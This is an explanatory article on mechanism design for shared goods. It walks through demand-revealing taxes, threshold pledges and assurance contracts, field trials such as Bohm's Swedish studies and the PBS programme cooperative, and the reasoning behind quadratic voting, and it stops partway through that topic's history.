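# Mechanism design for collective decisions: quadratic voting, quadratic funding and participatory budgeting outside blockchains

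## Shared goods, hidden preferences and what a mechanism does

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. A designer starts with a desired outcome, such as a town building the parks its residents value and no others, and works backwards to rules that produce it when residents act in their own interests. The economist Leonid Hurwicz began the formal theory in 1960, and in 2007 he shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for it with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson.

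Some of the hardest problems in mechanism design concern choices that a group has to share. Designers and governments have tried several rules for making them. In quadratic voting, each voter gets an equal budget of credits, and casting v votes on one issue uses v² of them. In quadratic funding, a sponsor tops up donations by a formula that favours projects with many donors. In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. All three respond to an old problem with what economists call public goods.

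### A lamp that nobody buys

A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it. For example, a lamp on a dark street with five households might cost €500. It is worth €300 to Ana, who comes home late, €150 to Ben, and €50 each to Cara, Dev and Eli. Their combined benefit is €600, so installing the lamp would raise total welfare (the sum of everyone's benefit, in money, minus the cost) by €100. But nobody will buy it alone, because even Ana, who values it most, would pay €500 for a benefit worth €300 to her.

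Passing a hat round does not reliably help. Dev can reason that if the others cover the cost, he gets the light for nothing, and if they fall short by more than he would ever give, his money changes nothing. Contributing is worthwhile for him only in the narrow case where his few euros close the gap. Everyone on the street can reason the same way. Free riding means leaving others to pay for a public good one also enjoys, and people can do it out of self-interest, without malice.

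Many public goods also come in amounts, so the street has to settle how much as well as whether. Suppose the lamp is up and each hour of light costs €1 in electricity. Late in the evening the next hour is worth 40 cents to Ana, 30 to Ben and 10 to each of the others, which comes to exactly €1. That is the moment to switch off. An hour earlier the five of them valued the light at more than it cost, and an hour later they will value it at less. In general the right amount q of a public good is the one at which the marginal benefits of all users (what one more unit is worth to each) add up to the marginal cost (what one more unit costs):

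$$MB_1(q) + MB_2(q) + \dots + MB_n(q) = MC(q)$$

The rule is different for bread because each loaf feeds one buyer, who can stop buying when the next loaf is worth less to them than its price. If Ana had been paying for the electricity alone, she would have switched off the lights once another hour was worth less than €1 to her, and the street would have gone dark too early.

### Why not just ask?

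The condition is hard to apply because people's marginal benefits are known only to them. The economist Paul Samuelson, who gave the theory of public goods its modern form in 1954, doubted that any procedure could reveal them, because "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the prize, treats much of the later work as a precise test of that conjecture.

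Suppose a planner asks the five households what the lamp is worth to them and splits the €500 in proportion to their answers. If everyone is honest, Ana pays €250. If she claims a value of only €200, the answers still add up to €500, so the planner installs the lamp and she pays €200. She therefore understates her value. But if Ben does the same and claims €100, the total falls to €450 and the planner doesn't install the lamp, though all five households would have been better off with it under the honest split.

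The planner might instead charge everybody a flat €100, whatever they answer. Some people then have reason to overstate the lamp's value, while others still have reason to understate it. Ana stands to gain €200 from the lamp and loses nothing by claiming that it is worth €5,000 to her. Dev stands to lose €50 and will say it is worthless. The sum of the answers then depends on how far each person was willing to lie.

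A vote avoids the exaggeration because each household can only vote for or against the lamp, but the result then ignores how much each household cares. With the flat charge, Ana and Ben vote for the lamp, Cara, Dev and Eli vote against it, and the street rejects a project worth more than it costs. A vote can also approve a project worth less than it costs. If the lamp were worth €110 to each of three households and nothing to the other two, it would pass by three votes to two, and the street would spend €500 on €330 of benefit.

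### Mechanisms, equilibria and telling the truth

The hat, the questionnaire and the vote are all mechanisms. A mechanism is a set of rules that fixes what each person may submit (a vote, a bid, a donation, a stated value) and the outcome and payments that follow from each possible combination of submissions. The rules here determine whether the lamp goes up and who pays what. To predict the result, economists look for an equilibrium, which is a set of submissions, one per person, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own.

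A mechanism is incentive compatible if each person does best by reporting their true preferences. Under the strong standard, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each person's best choice whatever anyone else does. Under the weak standard, honesty is best on average, given each person's beliefs about the others and assuming the others are honest. A yes-or-no majority vote meets the strong standard because voting against the side one prefers can hurt that side but never help it.

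According to the revelation principle, any result that a mechanism produces in equilibrium can also be produced by one that asks people for their preferences and gives them no reason to lie. Suppose people bluff their way through several rounds of bidding. A designer could replace the bidding with a service that asks each person for their true preferences and then bluffs on their behalf exactly as they would have done. Nobody would have a reason to lie to the service, and the result would be the same. So if no truthful mechanism can reach some goal, no other mechanism can reach it either under the same standard of equilibrium.

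An incentive-compatible mechanism may still give people little reason to report their preferences honestly. Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, pointed out that under the truthful procedure they studied, one person's report matters only when it changes the group's decision. That almost never happens in a large population, so the incentive to be honest remains but is very weak. They analysed asking a random sample instead, mainly to reduce the subsidies the procedure requires, and found that the best sample size grows no faster than the cube root of the population.

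### Two limits

When a vote has more than two options, people can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. Suppose the same five neighbours can have a lamp, a bench or a tree, and the most votes win, with ties going to the lamp. Two of them want the lamp and two want the bench. Eli likes the tree best, then the bench, then the lamp. If he votes honestly, the lamp wins the tie, so he does better by voting for the bench, which then wins.

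Changing the voting rule can change where this problem arises but cannot remove it. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that when at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, every voting rule that doesn't use chance either makes one person a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting. Gibbard's version covers any kind of ballot, including those on which voters distribute points or credits that have no use outside the vote.

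The theorem shows that in some situations a voter can gain by voting strategically, but not that voters will recognise those situations. Eli had to know how the other four would vote. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) identifies a much narrower class of lies, those a group can see are advantageous just by knowing which outcomes each report leaves open. The theorem therefore does not settle how much damage strategic voting does under a given rule, which is a practical question.

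Payments avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite result by removing one of its assumptions. If people can pay and receive money, the planner already knows part of everyone's preferences, namely that each person would rather pay less. In the early 1970s Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves used this to design payments that make honesty a dominant strategy and lead the group to carry out the project exactly when it is worth its cost. The best-known example is the demand-revealing tax, which charges a person whose report changes the group's decision. According to the Academy, economists had generally believed that payments with both properties were impossible.

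Green and Laffont (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, showed that the mechanisms Groves proposed are the only ones in which truth-telling is a dominant strategy and the result is efficient. In general their budgets do not balance, because the payments total more or less than the project costs. So no mechanism for public goods can always be truthful, efficient and budget-balanced.

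An example with two neighbours and a €100 lamp shows why. The neighbours value the lamp at $v_1$ and $v_2$, which can be any amounts.

For neighbour 1 to report truthfully, her payment for a given outcome cannot depend on her own report. Otherwise she would pick whichever report gave that outcome at the lowest payment. So neighbour 2's report alone fixes what neighbour 1 pays if the lamp goes up and what she pays if it does not. Her payment when there is no lamp is denoted $h_1(v_2)$.

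Efficiency requires the lamp to go up exactly when $v_1$ is at least $100 - v_2$. Neighbour 1 will want the lamp in exactly those cases only if it adds exactly $100 - v_2$ to her bill. The same reasoning applies to neighbour 2, whose payment when there is no lamp is $h_2(v_1)$.

Now balance the budget. Without a lamp, the payments must add up to zero, so $h_1(v_2) + h_2(v_1) = 0$. With a lamp they must add up to 100, which works out as $h_1(v_2) + h_2(v_1) = v_1 + v_2 - 100$. Try values of 40 and 80:

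| Neighbour 1's value | Neighbour 2's value | Lamp? | A balanced budget needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | no | $h_1(40) + h_2(40) = 0$ |
| 80 | 80 | yes | $h_1(80) + h_2(80) = 60$ |
| 40 | 80 | yes | $h_1(80) + h_2(40) = 20$ |
| 80 | 40 | yes | $h_1(40) + h_2(80) = 20$ |

The first two rows together require the four unknown payments to sum to 60, but the last two require the same payments to sum to 40, so no choice of payments can satisfy all four rows.

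If the planner shares a surplus among the participants, the Academy notes, they lose their reason to be truthful, and if the planner throws it away, the group has wasted it. Careful refunds can do better, provided that each person's refund depends only on other people's reports. Guo (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, constructed refunds for the build-or-not problem that never leave a deficit and whose worst-case loss, as a share of the attainable welfare, shrinks to zero as the group grows. The proven rate, 1/log log n for a group of n people, is extremely slow, since log log n is only about 2.6 for a million people and 3.1 for eight billion. Guo also does not require that everyone end up better off.

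That last requirement matters whenever people can refuse to take part. If nobody may end up worse off than without the project, a truthful and efficient mechanism cannot guarantee that it will avoid an outside subsidy, so it cannot guarantee exact balance either. In *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, Nakamura (2026) worked out what prior knowledge would let a planner overcome these limits. Under one such scheme for n people, the planner must know the largest possible joint gain to within one part in n to avoid a subsidy, and must know it exactly to balance the budget. Two landowners settling a boundary might have a good enough estimate to avoid a subsidy. A town of a thousand would need one accurate to within a tenth of a per cent, and a planner who knew that much would have little need to ask residents what they want.

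Requiring only the weak standard of truthfulness helps more. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that if honesty need only be best on average, a mechanism can be efficient and balance its budget. But some people would rather not take part, so participation has to be compulsory. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite found in 1990 that when participation is voluntary and the decision must be unanimous, the chance of funding a project tends to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows the project could make them all better off. The Academy suggests a historical parallel in English villages, which agreed on drainage and the enclosure of open fields much earlier than French ones, arguably because the French villages needed unanimity. In practice, then, much of the money for shared goods comes from taxes, and the open question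 is how to decide what to spend it on.

### Where the theory already works, and where the subject lies

Mechanism design is already in routine use. Governments sell radio spectrum licences in auctions that economists helped to design. Kidney exchange programmes let patients whose willing donors are a poor match swap donors. Cities including New York and Boston assign school places with an algorithm that uses families' ranked lists. All of these allocate private goods, which *Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, the plain-language summary of the 2007 prize, defines as goods that one person's consumption denies to another. With private goods, incentive problems often shrink as the group grows, since a single bidder in a large auction has little to gain by bidding below its true value. With public goods, the Academy observes, they often get worse. Quadratic voting, quadratic funding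 and participatory budgeting all deal with public goods.

Many early trials of quadratic funding ran on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly and that people use to hold and move cryptocurrency. A trial counts as outside blockchains if a government, charity, company or community group ran it, the money was ordinary currency (or voters spent credits with no market price), and the organiser kept the votes or donations in its own records instead of on a public ledger. A charity's trial is therefore excluded if it pays grants in cryptocurrency. The origin of the idea or software does not matter, so a city's trial can use a formula borrowed from cryptocurrency enthusiasts and still count if the city spends its own budget and counts its own ballots.

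The distinction matters because rules that reward the number of supporters depend heavily on each supporter being a separate person. A city can check ballots against a register of residents, whereas opening another account on a public ledger costs almost nothing. A result first established in a blockchain trial is still evidence about the formula, but it is weaker evidence about how taxpayers or ordinary donors would behave under it.

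## Two older designs: the demand-revealing tax and the threshold pledge

Economists had developed two answers to the public goods problem before anyone proposed quadratic voting or quadratic funding. The demand-revealing tax requires everyone in the group to take part, and their reports show whether a project is worth its cost. A threshold pledge is voluntary and shows only whether enough people will pay.

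### A tax on changing the result

Ines, Jon and Kim are deciding whether to install a lamp that costs €90. They agree that each will pay €30 if it is installed. The lamp is worth €70 to Ines, €20 to Jon and €15 to Kim, so after paying their shares Ines would be €40 better off, Jon €10 worse off and Kim €15 worse off. An organiser asks them for these net values, adds them up and installs the lamp if the total is above zero. The total is €15, so the organiser installs it. A majority vote would have rejected it by two to one.

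The organiser then works out what the group would have decided without each person's report. Without Ines, the total would be −25 and the lamp would not go up. Her report changed the decision and cost the other two €25 between them, so she pays a €25 tax on top of her €30. Without Jon the total would be +25, and without Kim +30. The lamp goes up in both cases, so neither owes tax.

| | Value | Share of cost | Net value | Total of the others' reports | Tax | Final gain |
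|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 70 | 30 | +40 | −25 | 25 | +15 |
| Jon | 20 | 30 | −10 | +25 | 0 | −10 |
| Kim | 15 | 30 | −15 | +30 | 0 | −15 |

Ines cannot change the size of her tax, which depends only on what Jon and Kim reported. Her own report determines only whether she gets the lamp at that price. If she reports more than €25, she gets the lamp and comes out €15 ahead, but with a lower report she gains nothing. If her true net value were only €20, an honest report would mean no lamp, while claiming €30 would get her the lamp and a €25 tax, leaving her €5 worse off. Jon could block the lamp by claiming a loss of more than €25, but he would then owe €25 in tax to avoid a loss of €10.

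The same reasoning covers every case. Let $s$ be the total of everyone else's reports. If $s$ is negative, a person can accept no lamp and pay nothing, or get the lamp and pay a tax of $|s|$. If $s$ is positive, the person can accept the lamp and pay no tax, or block it and pay a tax of $s$. Changing the outcome is worth the tax exactly when the person's true net value is opposite in sign to $s$ and larger in size, and an honest report changes the outcome in exactly those cases. *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock, 1976) brought Clarke's idea to a wider audience of economists and described each voter's right under the rule as an "entitlement to the consequence of one's abstention".

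The tax also works with more than two options. In an example from Tideman and Tullock, three voters state in dollars what options A, B and C are worth to them:

| | A | B | C | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 40 | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 80 | 70 | |

Majority voting produces a cycle here, since A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Adding up the dollars selects A. Without voter 1, C would have beaten A by 70 to 40, so voter 1 owes the difference of $30. Without voter 3, B would have beaten A by 80 to 50, so voter 3 also owes $30. The method counts every voter's dollars equally, so someone with more money to offer has more weight.

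### The money nobody may keep

The three neighbours have now paid €115 for a €90 lamp. Refunding the extra €25 to them would give them a reason to misreport their values. Suppose they split it equally, at €8.33 each. Jon can then raise his refund by overstating his loss. If he reports −20 instead of −10, the total stays positive and the lamp still goes up, but Ines's tax rises to €35 and Jon's share of it to €11.67. Kim has the same incentive. If Jon reports −20 and Kim reports −25, the total falls to −5 and the neighbours lose a lamp worth more to them than it costs.

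Tideman and Tullock therefore wanted the group to waste the money or give it to people who had no vote, perhaps by having two communities swap their surpluses. They also thought that with more than about a hundred voters, an equal refund would do little harm. They estimated that when a large population chooses how much of a public good to buy, the taxes total roughly one voter's ordinary share of the cost. For the US federal budget of the time, that was about $2,000, or a thousandth of a penny per person. The waste hardly matters at that scale, but they conceded that the reward for an honest report is just as tiny. Green and Laffont hoped to fix this weakness by polling a sample.

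Collusion is harder to dismiss. Suppose three neighbours would split the cost of a €90 lamp equally, and it is worth €35 to each of two of them and €5 to the third. The lamp is worth €75 in all, so it should not be installed, and honest net values of +5, +5 and −25 would stop it. If the two supporters agree to claim +100 each, the total becomes +175. Without either supporter's report, the other's +100 still outweighs the −25, so neither report changes the decision and neither supporter pays any tax. The third neighbour pays €30 for a lamp worth €5 to them. If only one supporter exaggerates, that person owes a €20 tax for a gain of €5.

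A pact like this needs trust, because a supporter who secretly reports +5 still gets the lamp untaxed and leaves the partner to pay the tax. But it needs no enforcement, because neither supporter gains by backing out. Tideman and Tullock calculated that when a group is choosing how much of a good to buy, each conspirator's gain rises with the square of the number of other conspirators, so a member of a ring of eleven gains a hundred times as much as a member of a pair. They still suspected that the tax was less vulnerable to coalitions than most voting methods, because a ring is hard to organise when the ballot covers many questions. They offered no evidence for this, and exaggerating costs the members of a large ring almost nothing.

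### What happened when people tried it

Student fraternities were among the few groups to make real decisions this way. Tideman (1983), in *An experiment in the demand-revealing process*, reported on groups of 10 to 60 people, who found the process rather time-consuming but not otherwise difficult. The result differed from a majority vote in about one case in ten. The gain from those different decisions was equal to 2.25 per cent of the benefit that fully efficient decisions would have brought, while the taxes came to 3.04 per cent of it. So if the fraternities had thrown the tax money away, they would have lost more in taxes than they gained from better decisions. Tideman expected the taxes to be a smaller percentage in larger groups. Many participants liked being able to show how strongly they felt, but others strongly resisted giving up one person, one vote.

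Their resistance may have been more than habit. Hoffmann and Renes, who ran an experiment in which people first voted on the decision rule itself, note that someone who dislikes a project often has a better chance of blocking it under an inefficient rule. Under majority voting, Jon and Kim defeat the lamp and pay nothing. Under the tax, they each pay €30 for something worth less to them, and the organiser cannot compensate them, because promising compensation would reward them for exaggerating their losses. If the three neighbours already know what the lamp is worth to each of them and vote on whether to adopt the tax, the tax loses by two to one. For the worst cases, Tideman and Tullock proposed constitutional limits, such as a rule that nobody may propose taking a person's house for a park without paying reasonable compensation.

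The Swedish economist Peter Bohm tested whether people lie as much as the theory predicts. In 1969 he invited 211 randomly chosen Stockholmers to Swedish Radio and asked how much they would pay to see a television programme that had not yet aired. They would see it only if their total offers covered the cost of showing it. Some would have to pay what they offered, or a fixed fraction of it, which gave them a reason to understate. Others would pay a flat 5 kronor or nothing, which gave most of them a reason to overstate. Bohm and Dufwenberg (2003), in *Politik på prov*, a report for the Swedish government on policy experiments, write that average offers did not differ significantly between these groups. Only a group that answered a hypothetical question, with no programme to see and nothing to pay, gave clearly higher figures. Bohm (1972), in *Estimating the demand for public goods*, concluded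 that economists may have exaggerated the danger of false reports.

The test was an easy one, however, because Bohm openly explained the temptation to lie, appealed to people's sense of duty and told them that others could see their answers. With at least five groups, each had only about forty members, too few to reveal a modest difference. The test was also run only once, whereas laboratory groups that repeatedly face the same decision about contributing usually start generously and then give less.

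Bohm's second test, in 1982, decided a real purchase. Swedish municipalities were trying to cut the energy their buildings used, and the national statistics office could turn census data into records of each municipality's building stock. Preparing the data would cost 200,000 kronor, however many municipalities used it. *Revealing demand for an actual public good* (Bohm 1984) describes the design. Bohm randomly divided all 279 municipalities into two halves and asked each municipality what access was worth to it. In one half, every municipality would pay the same percentage of its stated value, just enough to cover the cost, so it had no reason to overstate. In the other half, a municipality would pay a flat 500 kronor if it valued the data at least that highly, so it had no reason to understate. The true average should then lie between the averages from the two halves.

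All but five municipalities answered. The first half stated an average value of 827 kronor and the second 889, a gap of 7 per cent. Multiplied by the number of replies, these averages put the total value of the data at between 227,000 and 244,000 kronor. Allowing for chance in the random division widened the range to between 190,000 and 280,000 kronor, with the cost near the bottom of it. The government's committee on statistics told the office to go ahead, and 130 municipalities received the data.

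Bohm had found a way to put limits on a group's total value without the demand-revealing tax, but his good was an easy case because access to it could be denied. The statistics office could refuse the data to any municipality that reported zero, whereas nobody can stop a neighbour from seeing by a street lamp. The method was also unfair, since some municipalities in the first half owed up to 10,000 kronor for what others got for 500. Bohm and Dufwenberg accept that this can make such an experiment politically difficult. *A Mechanism for Allocating the Expenses of Public Goods* later proposed two fixes. One randomly gives each participant a reason either to overstate or to understate, and the other makes reporting the true value at least as good for the participant as reporting anything else.

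The longest trial was in American television. From 1974, the local stations of the Public Broadcasting Service (PBS) used a scheme called the Station Program Cooperative to choose which national programmes to pay for together. According to *An Experimental Examination of Auction Mechanisms for Discrete Public Goods* (Ferejohn, Forsythe and colleagues, 1982), they picked roughly 30 programmes from more than 100 proposals. In each round of buying, stations marked the programmes they would take at the current prices, and the organisers then set each programme's new price by dividing its cost among the stations that still wanted it.

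Such a procedure raises its own money, but it can reject programmes worth more than they cost. Suppose a programme costs 100, three stations value it at 60, 30 and 25, and buyers share the cost equally. Each station faces a price of 33.3, so the stations that value it at 30 and 25 drop out. The remaining station then faces the full 100 and drops out too, so the programme is not made, although the three stations together value it at 115. The demand-revealing tax avoids this because one person's surplus can outweigh another's loss. In *An Experimental Analysis of Decision-making Procedures for Discrete Public Goods*, Ferejohn, Forsythe and Noll (1979) compared a laboratory version of the Cooperative with a procedure that Green and Laffont had proposed.

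PBS gave up the scheme for other reasons. A committee of station executives suspended the Cooperative in 1990, and PBS planned to disband it and let one executive, Jennifer Lawson, choose the programmes. In the Los Angeles Times' *Changing the Mix of PBS Programs* (1990), the head of the Los Angeles station KCET called the Cooperative "beautiful in theory" but a slow-moving bureaucracy. Lawson, who stood to gain the power to choose, complained that stations had used the vote to push their own series, even stale ones, and would not fund new ones. Some stations disagreed, and the president of the New York station WNET thought that having so many people share the decision had shielded programmes from special interests. James Day, a historian of public television who had helped to found one of its first stations, also criticised the ballot. Day (1995), in *The Vanishing Vision*, called it clumsy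 and ineffective.

None of the three methods became standard practice. The tax requires people to accept a charge that seems bizarre (Tideman and Tullock's word), and its gain over majority voting was small in the one setting where anyone measured it. Bohm's method suits a one-off purchase that an organiser can withhold from those who will not pay. The Cooperative worked for sixteen years, among professional buyers with budgets to spend, until PBS came to value speed over giving every station a say.

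### Promises that bind only together

The threshold pledge lets Ines, Jon and Kim divide the cost of their lamp so that all three gain. Each of them names a sum, and nobody pays anything unless the sums reach €90. Pledges of €60, €18 and €12 would be enough, leaving Ines €10 better off, Jon €2 and Kim €3. Nobody has a reason to change their pledge, because a higher one only costs more and a lower one loses the lamp. The tax got the lamp built at Jon's and Kim's expense, but here no one pays more than the lamp is worth to them.

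The refund removes people's fear of giving to a project that then falls short, but they may still hold back in the hope that others will pay. Jon would prefer to pledge €10 and have Ines pledge €68, and the rule does not determine which split they will reach. There is also a bad equilibrium in which nobody pledges. If Jon and Kim pledge nothing, Ines would have to pay €90 for a lamp worth €70 to her, so she pledges nothing either. Neither Jon nor Kim could then change the outcome alone with any sensible pledge.

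Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) developed a theory of the pledge in *Provision of Public Goods*. They argued that careful players should avoid the bad equilibria if they rule out pledges that could never serve them better than some alternative, expect others to do the same and allow for occasional mistakes. The remaining outcomes form what economists call the core, in which no subgroup could do better on its own. For a single lamp, this means that the lamp is installed, the pledges exactly cover its cost and nobody pays more than it is worth to them. Voluntary giving can therefore be efficient without a planner or compulsion, contrary to the standard economic view that free riding makes private provision inefficient.

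The theory assumes that everyone knows what the good is worth to everyone else. Bagnoli and McKee (1991), in *Voluntary Contribution Games*, gave laboratory groups this information, along with the threshold and one another's incomes, and the results supported the prediction of efficient outcomes. Neighbours rarely know this much about each other. Rondeau, Schulze and Poe (1999), in *Voluntary revelation of the demand for public goods*, ran a single round in conditions closer to a real appeal, with refunds if the drive failed and a proportional rebate of any excess if it succeeded. In large groups whose members valued the good differently, the pledges added up to about what the good was worth to the group. The rule does not make pledging the good's full value to oneself the best strategy for any one person, so the finding describes how people behave and could change with the setting.

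*Alternative rebate rules in the provision of a threshold public good* compared three ways of handling money offered above the threshold: keeping it, returning it and spending it on more of the good. Groups reached the threshold about equally often under all three rules, but people offered most when the excess would buy more of the good.

List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested the idea on people who had not signed up for an experiment. They wrote to 3,000 households on behalf of a university's capital campaign, varying whether donors would get their money back if the campaign missed its target and how much of the target the university said it already had. Refunds increased contributions by about 20 per cent. Increasing the announced seed money from 10 to 67 per cent of the target increased them nearly sixfold. Donors evidently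 cared much more about whether the project looked likely to happen than about losing their gift if it did not.

The other test, reported by Steven Rose and colleagues in 2002, involved customers of Niagara Mohawk, a power company in New York State. Customers could add $6 a month to their bills for a renewable energy and tree-planting programme, and would get their money back if too few households joined. About a fifth of those the company reached by telephone signed up, whereas most utilities' green tariffs attract only a few per cent of customers. The personal calls probably explain part of the difference, since ordinary green tariffs mostly rely on customers coming forward themselves.

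### Paying people when the drive fails

Someone who expects a plain pledge to fail neither gains nor loses by signing, so a little pessimism or inconvenience is enough to keep people away. The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract as a remedy in 1998. An entrepreneur organises the drive and promises signers their money back plus a bonus if it fails. Kling, in *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods*, quotes Tabarrok's later description of this as "a simple twist" on crowdfunding.

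Suppose ten people value a good at €15 each and it costs €100. The entrepreneur asks each of them to pledge €12, the contract takes effect only if all ten sign, and signers get €2 each if it does not. Any one of the ten then faces these results:

| What the other nine do | Signing brings | Not signing brings |
|---|---|---|
| All nine sign | 15 − 12 = 3 | 0 |
| At least one does not | 2 | 0 |

Signing is better in both rows, so all ten should sign whatever they expect the others to do. The entrepreneur collects €120, pays €100 for the good, keeps €20 and never has to pay a bonus. Without the bonus, signing and not signing would both yield zero in the second row, so someone who expected the pledge to fail would have no reason to sign.

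The guarantee holds only if all ten people value the good at more than €12 and the entrepreneur knows that they do. If one of them values it at only €10, she loses €2 by signing when the others all sign, so she should refuse, and the entrepreneur owes the other nine a total of €18. An entrepreneur who gains €20 from each success and loses €18 on each failure of this kind has to succeed about 47 per cent of the time to break even. People who expect a failure also have a reason to sign for a good they do not want so that they can collect the bonus.

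Dropping the unanimity requirement removes that danger but allows free riding again. If nine signatures are enough (nine pledges of €12 still cover the €100), a person who sees that the other nine have signed gains €15 by staying out and only €3 by signing, so signing is no longer always better. The nine have no reason to withdraw, since the drive would fail if any one of them did. The contract can still succeed, but the ten now have to settle who gets the good without paying.

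### What pledges cannot settle

Crowdfunding websites have made the plain threshold pledge common. Kickstarter, the best known, charges backers only if a campaign reaches its goal by its deadline, and roughly two in five do. Ethan Mollick, who studied some 48,500 Kickstarter projects in 2014, found that the unsuccessful ones had raised about a tenth of their goals on average, while most successful ones had only just passed theirs. This fits the theory's two kinds of equilibrium, in which people either contribute enough to reach the goal or stay away together, though many of the failures were surely just unpopular ideas.

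Most of these campaigns sell something, such as a game or a gadget, that only the backers receive, so their results are weak evidence about free riding. Civic crowdfunding is a closer test. The British site Spacehive applies the same all-or-nothing rule to parks, playgrounds and community halls. Public bodies, including the Mayor of London, have pledged money to Spacehive campaigns that could show local support. These pledges work like the university's seed money, so a successful campaign doesn't prove that residents would have paid for the project themselves.

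A drive does not measure what a project is worth, even when it works perfectly. When all ten people sign at €12, the entrepreneur learns that each values the good at €12 or more, but not whether its total value to them is €120 or €1,200. A failed drive can be far more misleading. If nine of the ten valued the good at €100 each and the tenth at €10, the unanimous contract would fail even though the project is worth €910 and costs €100.

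Separate drives also cannot choose between projects. Suppose the ten would each gain €15 from a lamp or from a bench, each costs €100, and nobody can afford more than one pledge of €12. If five back the lamp and five back the bench, each drive raises only €60, although either would have succeeded if all ten had backed it. If both succeeded, the totals would not show which one people valued more. A city with a fixed budget and fifty proposals faces this problem every year and needs a rule that compares the proposals.

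Finally, a drive that runs for weeks gives people a reason to wait. Someone who holds off until the last day can see whether the money is needed and, if it is not, benefit without paying. When many people do this, the total stays low and potential donors expect the drive to fail. Timothy Cason, Alex Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas tested a remedy in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* (2021), in which laboratory groups had to raise money for threshold projects by a deadline. Groups funded more projects when their members were promised a bonus if the drive failed, and paying it only on early pledges worked about as well as paying it on all of them. The experimenters paid for these bonuses, whereas a neighbourhood would first have to find someone willing to fund them.

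## Quadratic voting: the price of a vote and the case for it

A threshold pledge doesn't let a town compare a lamp with a bench, and a majority vote doesn't measure how much each resident cares about either. Quadratic voting lets people cast several votes on the issues that matter most to them, but each extra vote costs more than the last.

### The rule

In the version with credits, every voter gets the same number, say 100, to spend on a ballot with several issues. Casting v votes for or against one issue costs v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, three cost 9 and ten cost 100. A voter could spend all 100 credits on 10 votes on one issue, or on 5 votes on each of four issues, at 25 credits per issue. Concentrating on one issue therefore gives the voter 10 votes in total instead of 20.

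For each issue, the organiser subtracts the votes against from the votes for. If the issues are separate yes-or-no questions, each one passes when its total is above zero. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) sets out a version in which the options compete and the one with the highest total wins.

Economists first worked out the theory for voters who pay in money, and the reason for the square is easier to see there.

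### Why the square

Take the lamp that Ines, Jon and Kim were considering, with net values of +€40, −€10 and −€15 and a total of +€15.

Suppose each of them can buy any number of votes, including fractions, for v² euros. A voter deciding whether to buy a little more compares the cost with the benefit. The benefit of one more vote is the value of winning, u, multiplied by the chance p that one more vote decides the result. The cost of one more vote is about 2v, the slope of v². (Going from three votes to four costs 7, and from four to five costs 9.) The voter stops buying when the two are equal:

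$$2v = pu, \quad \text{so} \quad v = \frac{pu}{2}$$

If everyone has the same p, everyone buys votes in proportion to how much they care, so the sum of the votes is positive exactly when the sum of the values is. If p is 0.2, Ines buys 4 votes for €16, Jon buys 1 against for €1, and Kim buys 1.5 against for €2.25. The total is +1.5, so the lamp goes up. A different p would change everyone's votes by the same factor and would not change the decision.

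Other prices do not have this property. *Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) considers prices of the form v^a, under which votes rise in proportion to u^(1/(a − 1)). The table applies three such prices to the lamp, first with the three neighbours and then with a fourth, Lou, who would be €20 worse off. With Lou included, the net values add up to −5, so the lamp should not go up.

| Price of v votes | Votes are proportional to | For and against, three neighbours | For and against, with Lou |
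|---|---|---|---|
| v^1.5 | u² | 1,600 to 325: lamp | 1,600 to 725: lamp |
| v² | u | 40 to 25: lamp | 40 to 45: no lamp |
| v³ | √u | 6.3 to 7.0: no lamp | 6.3 to 11.5: no lamp |

Only the squared price gives the right answer both times. The flatter price gives too much weight to Ines's strong feelings, and the steeper one gives too much weight to the number of people on each side.

A linear price, at which every vote costs the same, is the extreme case of the first error. If one vote is worth buying, so is the next, and the voter who cares most keeps buying until their side is sure to win. Lalley and Weyl call this "dictatorship of the most intense voter". At the other extreme, as the price rises ever more steeply with each extra vote, everyone ends up buying one vote and the result is a majority vote.

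Lalley and Weyl proved that if all voters share the same p, a pricing rule leads to the better option for every group size and every set of values if and only if it is quadratic. The cost of the last vote has to rise in proportion to the number of votes, which happens only if v votes cost v² or a multiple of it. Eguia and Xefteris showed in *Implementation by vote-buying mechanisms* that the condition is looser in a large electorate, where only the shape of the price near zero matters because each person buys very few votes.

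Unlike the proceeds of the demand-revealing tax, the money paid for votes can go back to the voters, each of whom receives an equal share of what the others paid. Jon cannot raise what Ines pays for votes, because that depends only on how many she buys. After refunds, Ines is €25.63 better off, Jon €1.88 worse off and Kim €8.75 worse off, so the whole €15 gain stays in the group. Green and Laffont's impossibility result does not rule out quadratic voting, because a person's best number of votes depends on what they expect others to do and the decision is only approximately efficient.

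### Where the idea came from

Groves and Ledyard (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, proposed a quadratic tax rule for a government that chooses how much of a public good to provide based on what people tell it. According to Lalley and Weyl, this was the first use of quadratic pricing for collective decisions, though it assumed that people know one another's preferences.

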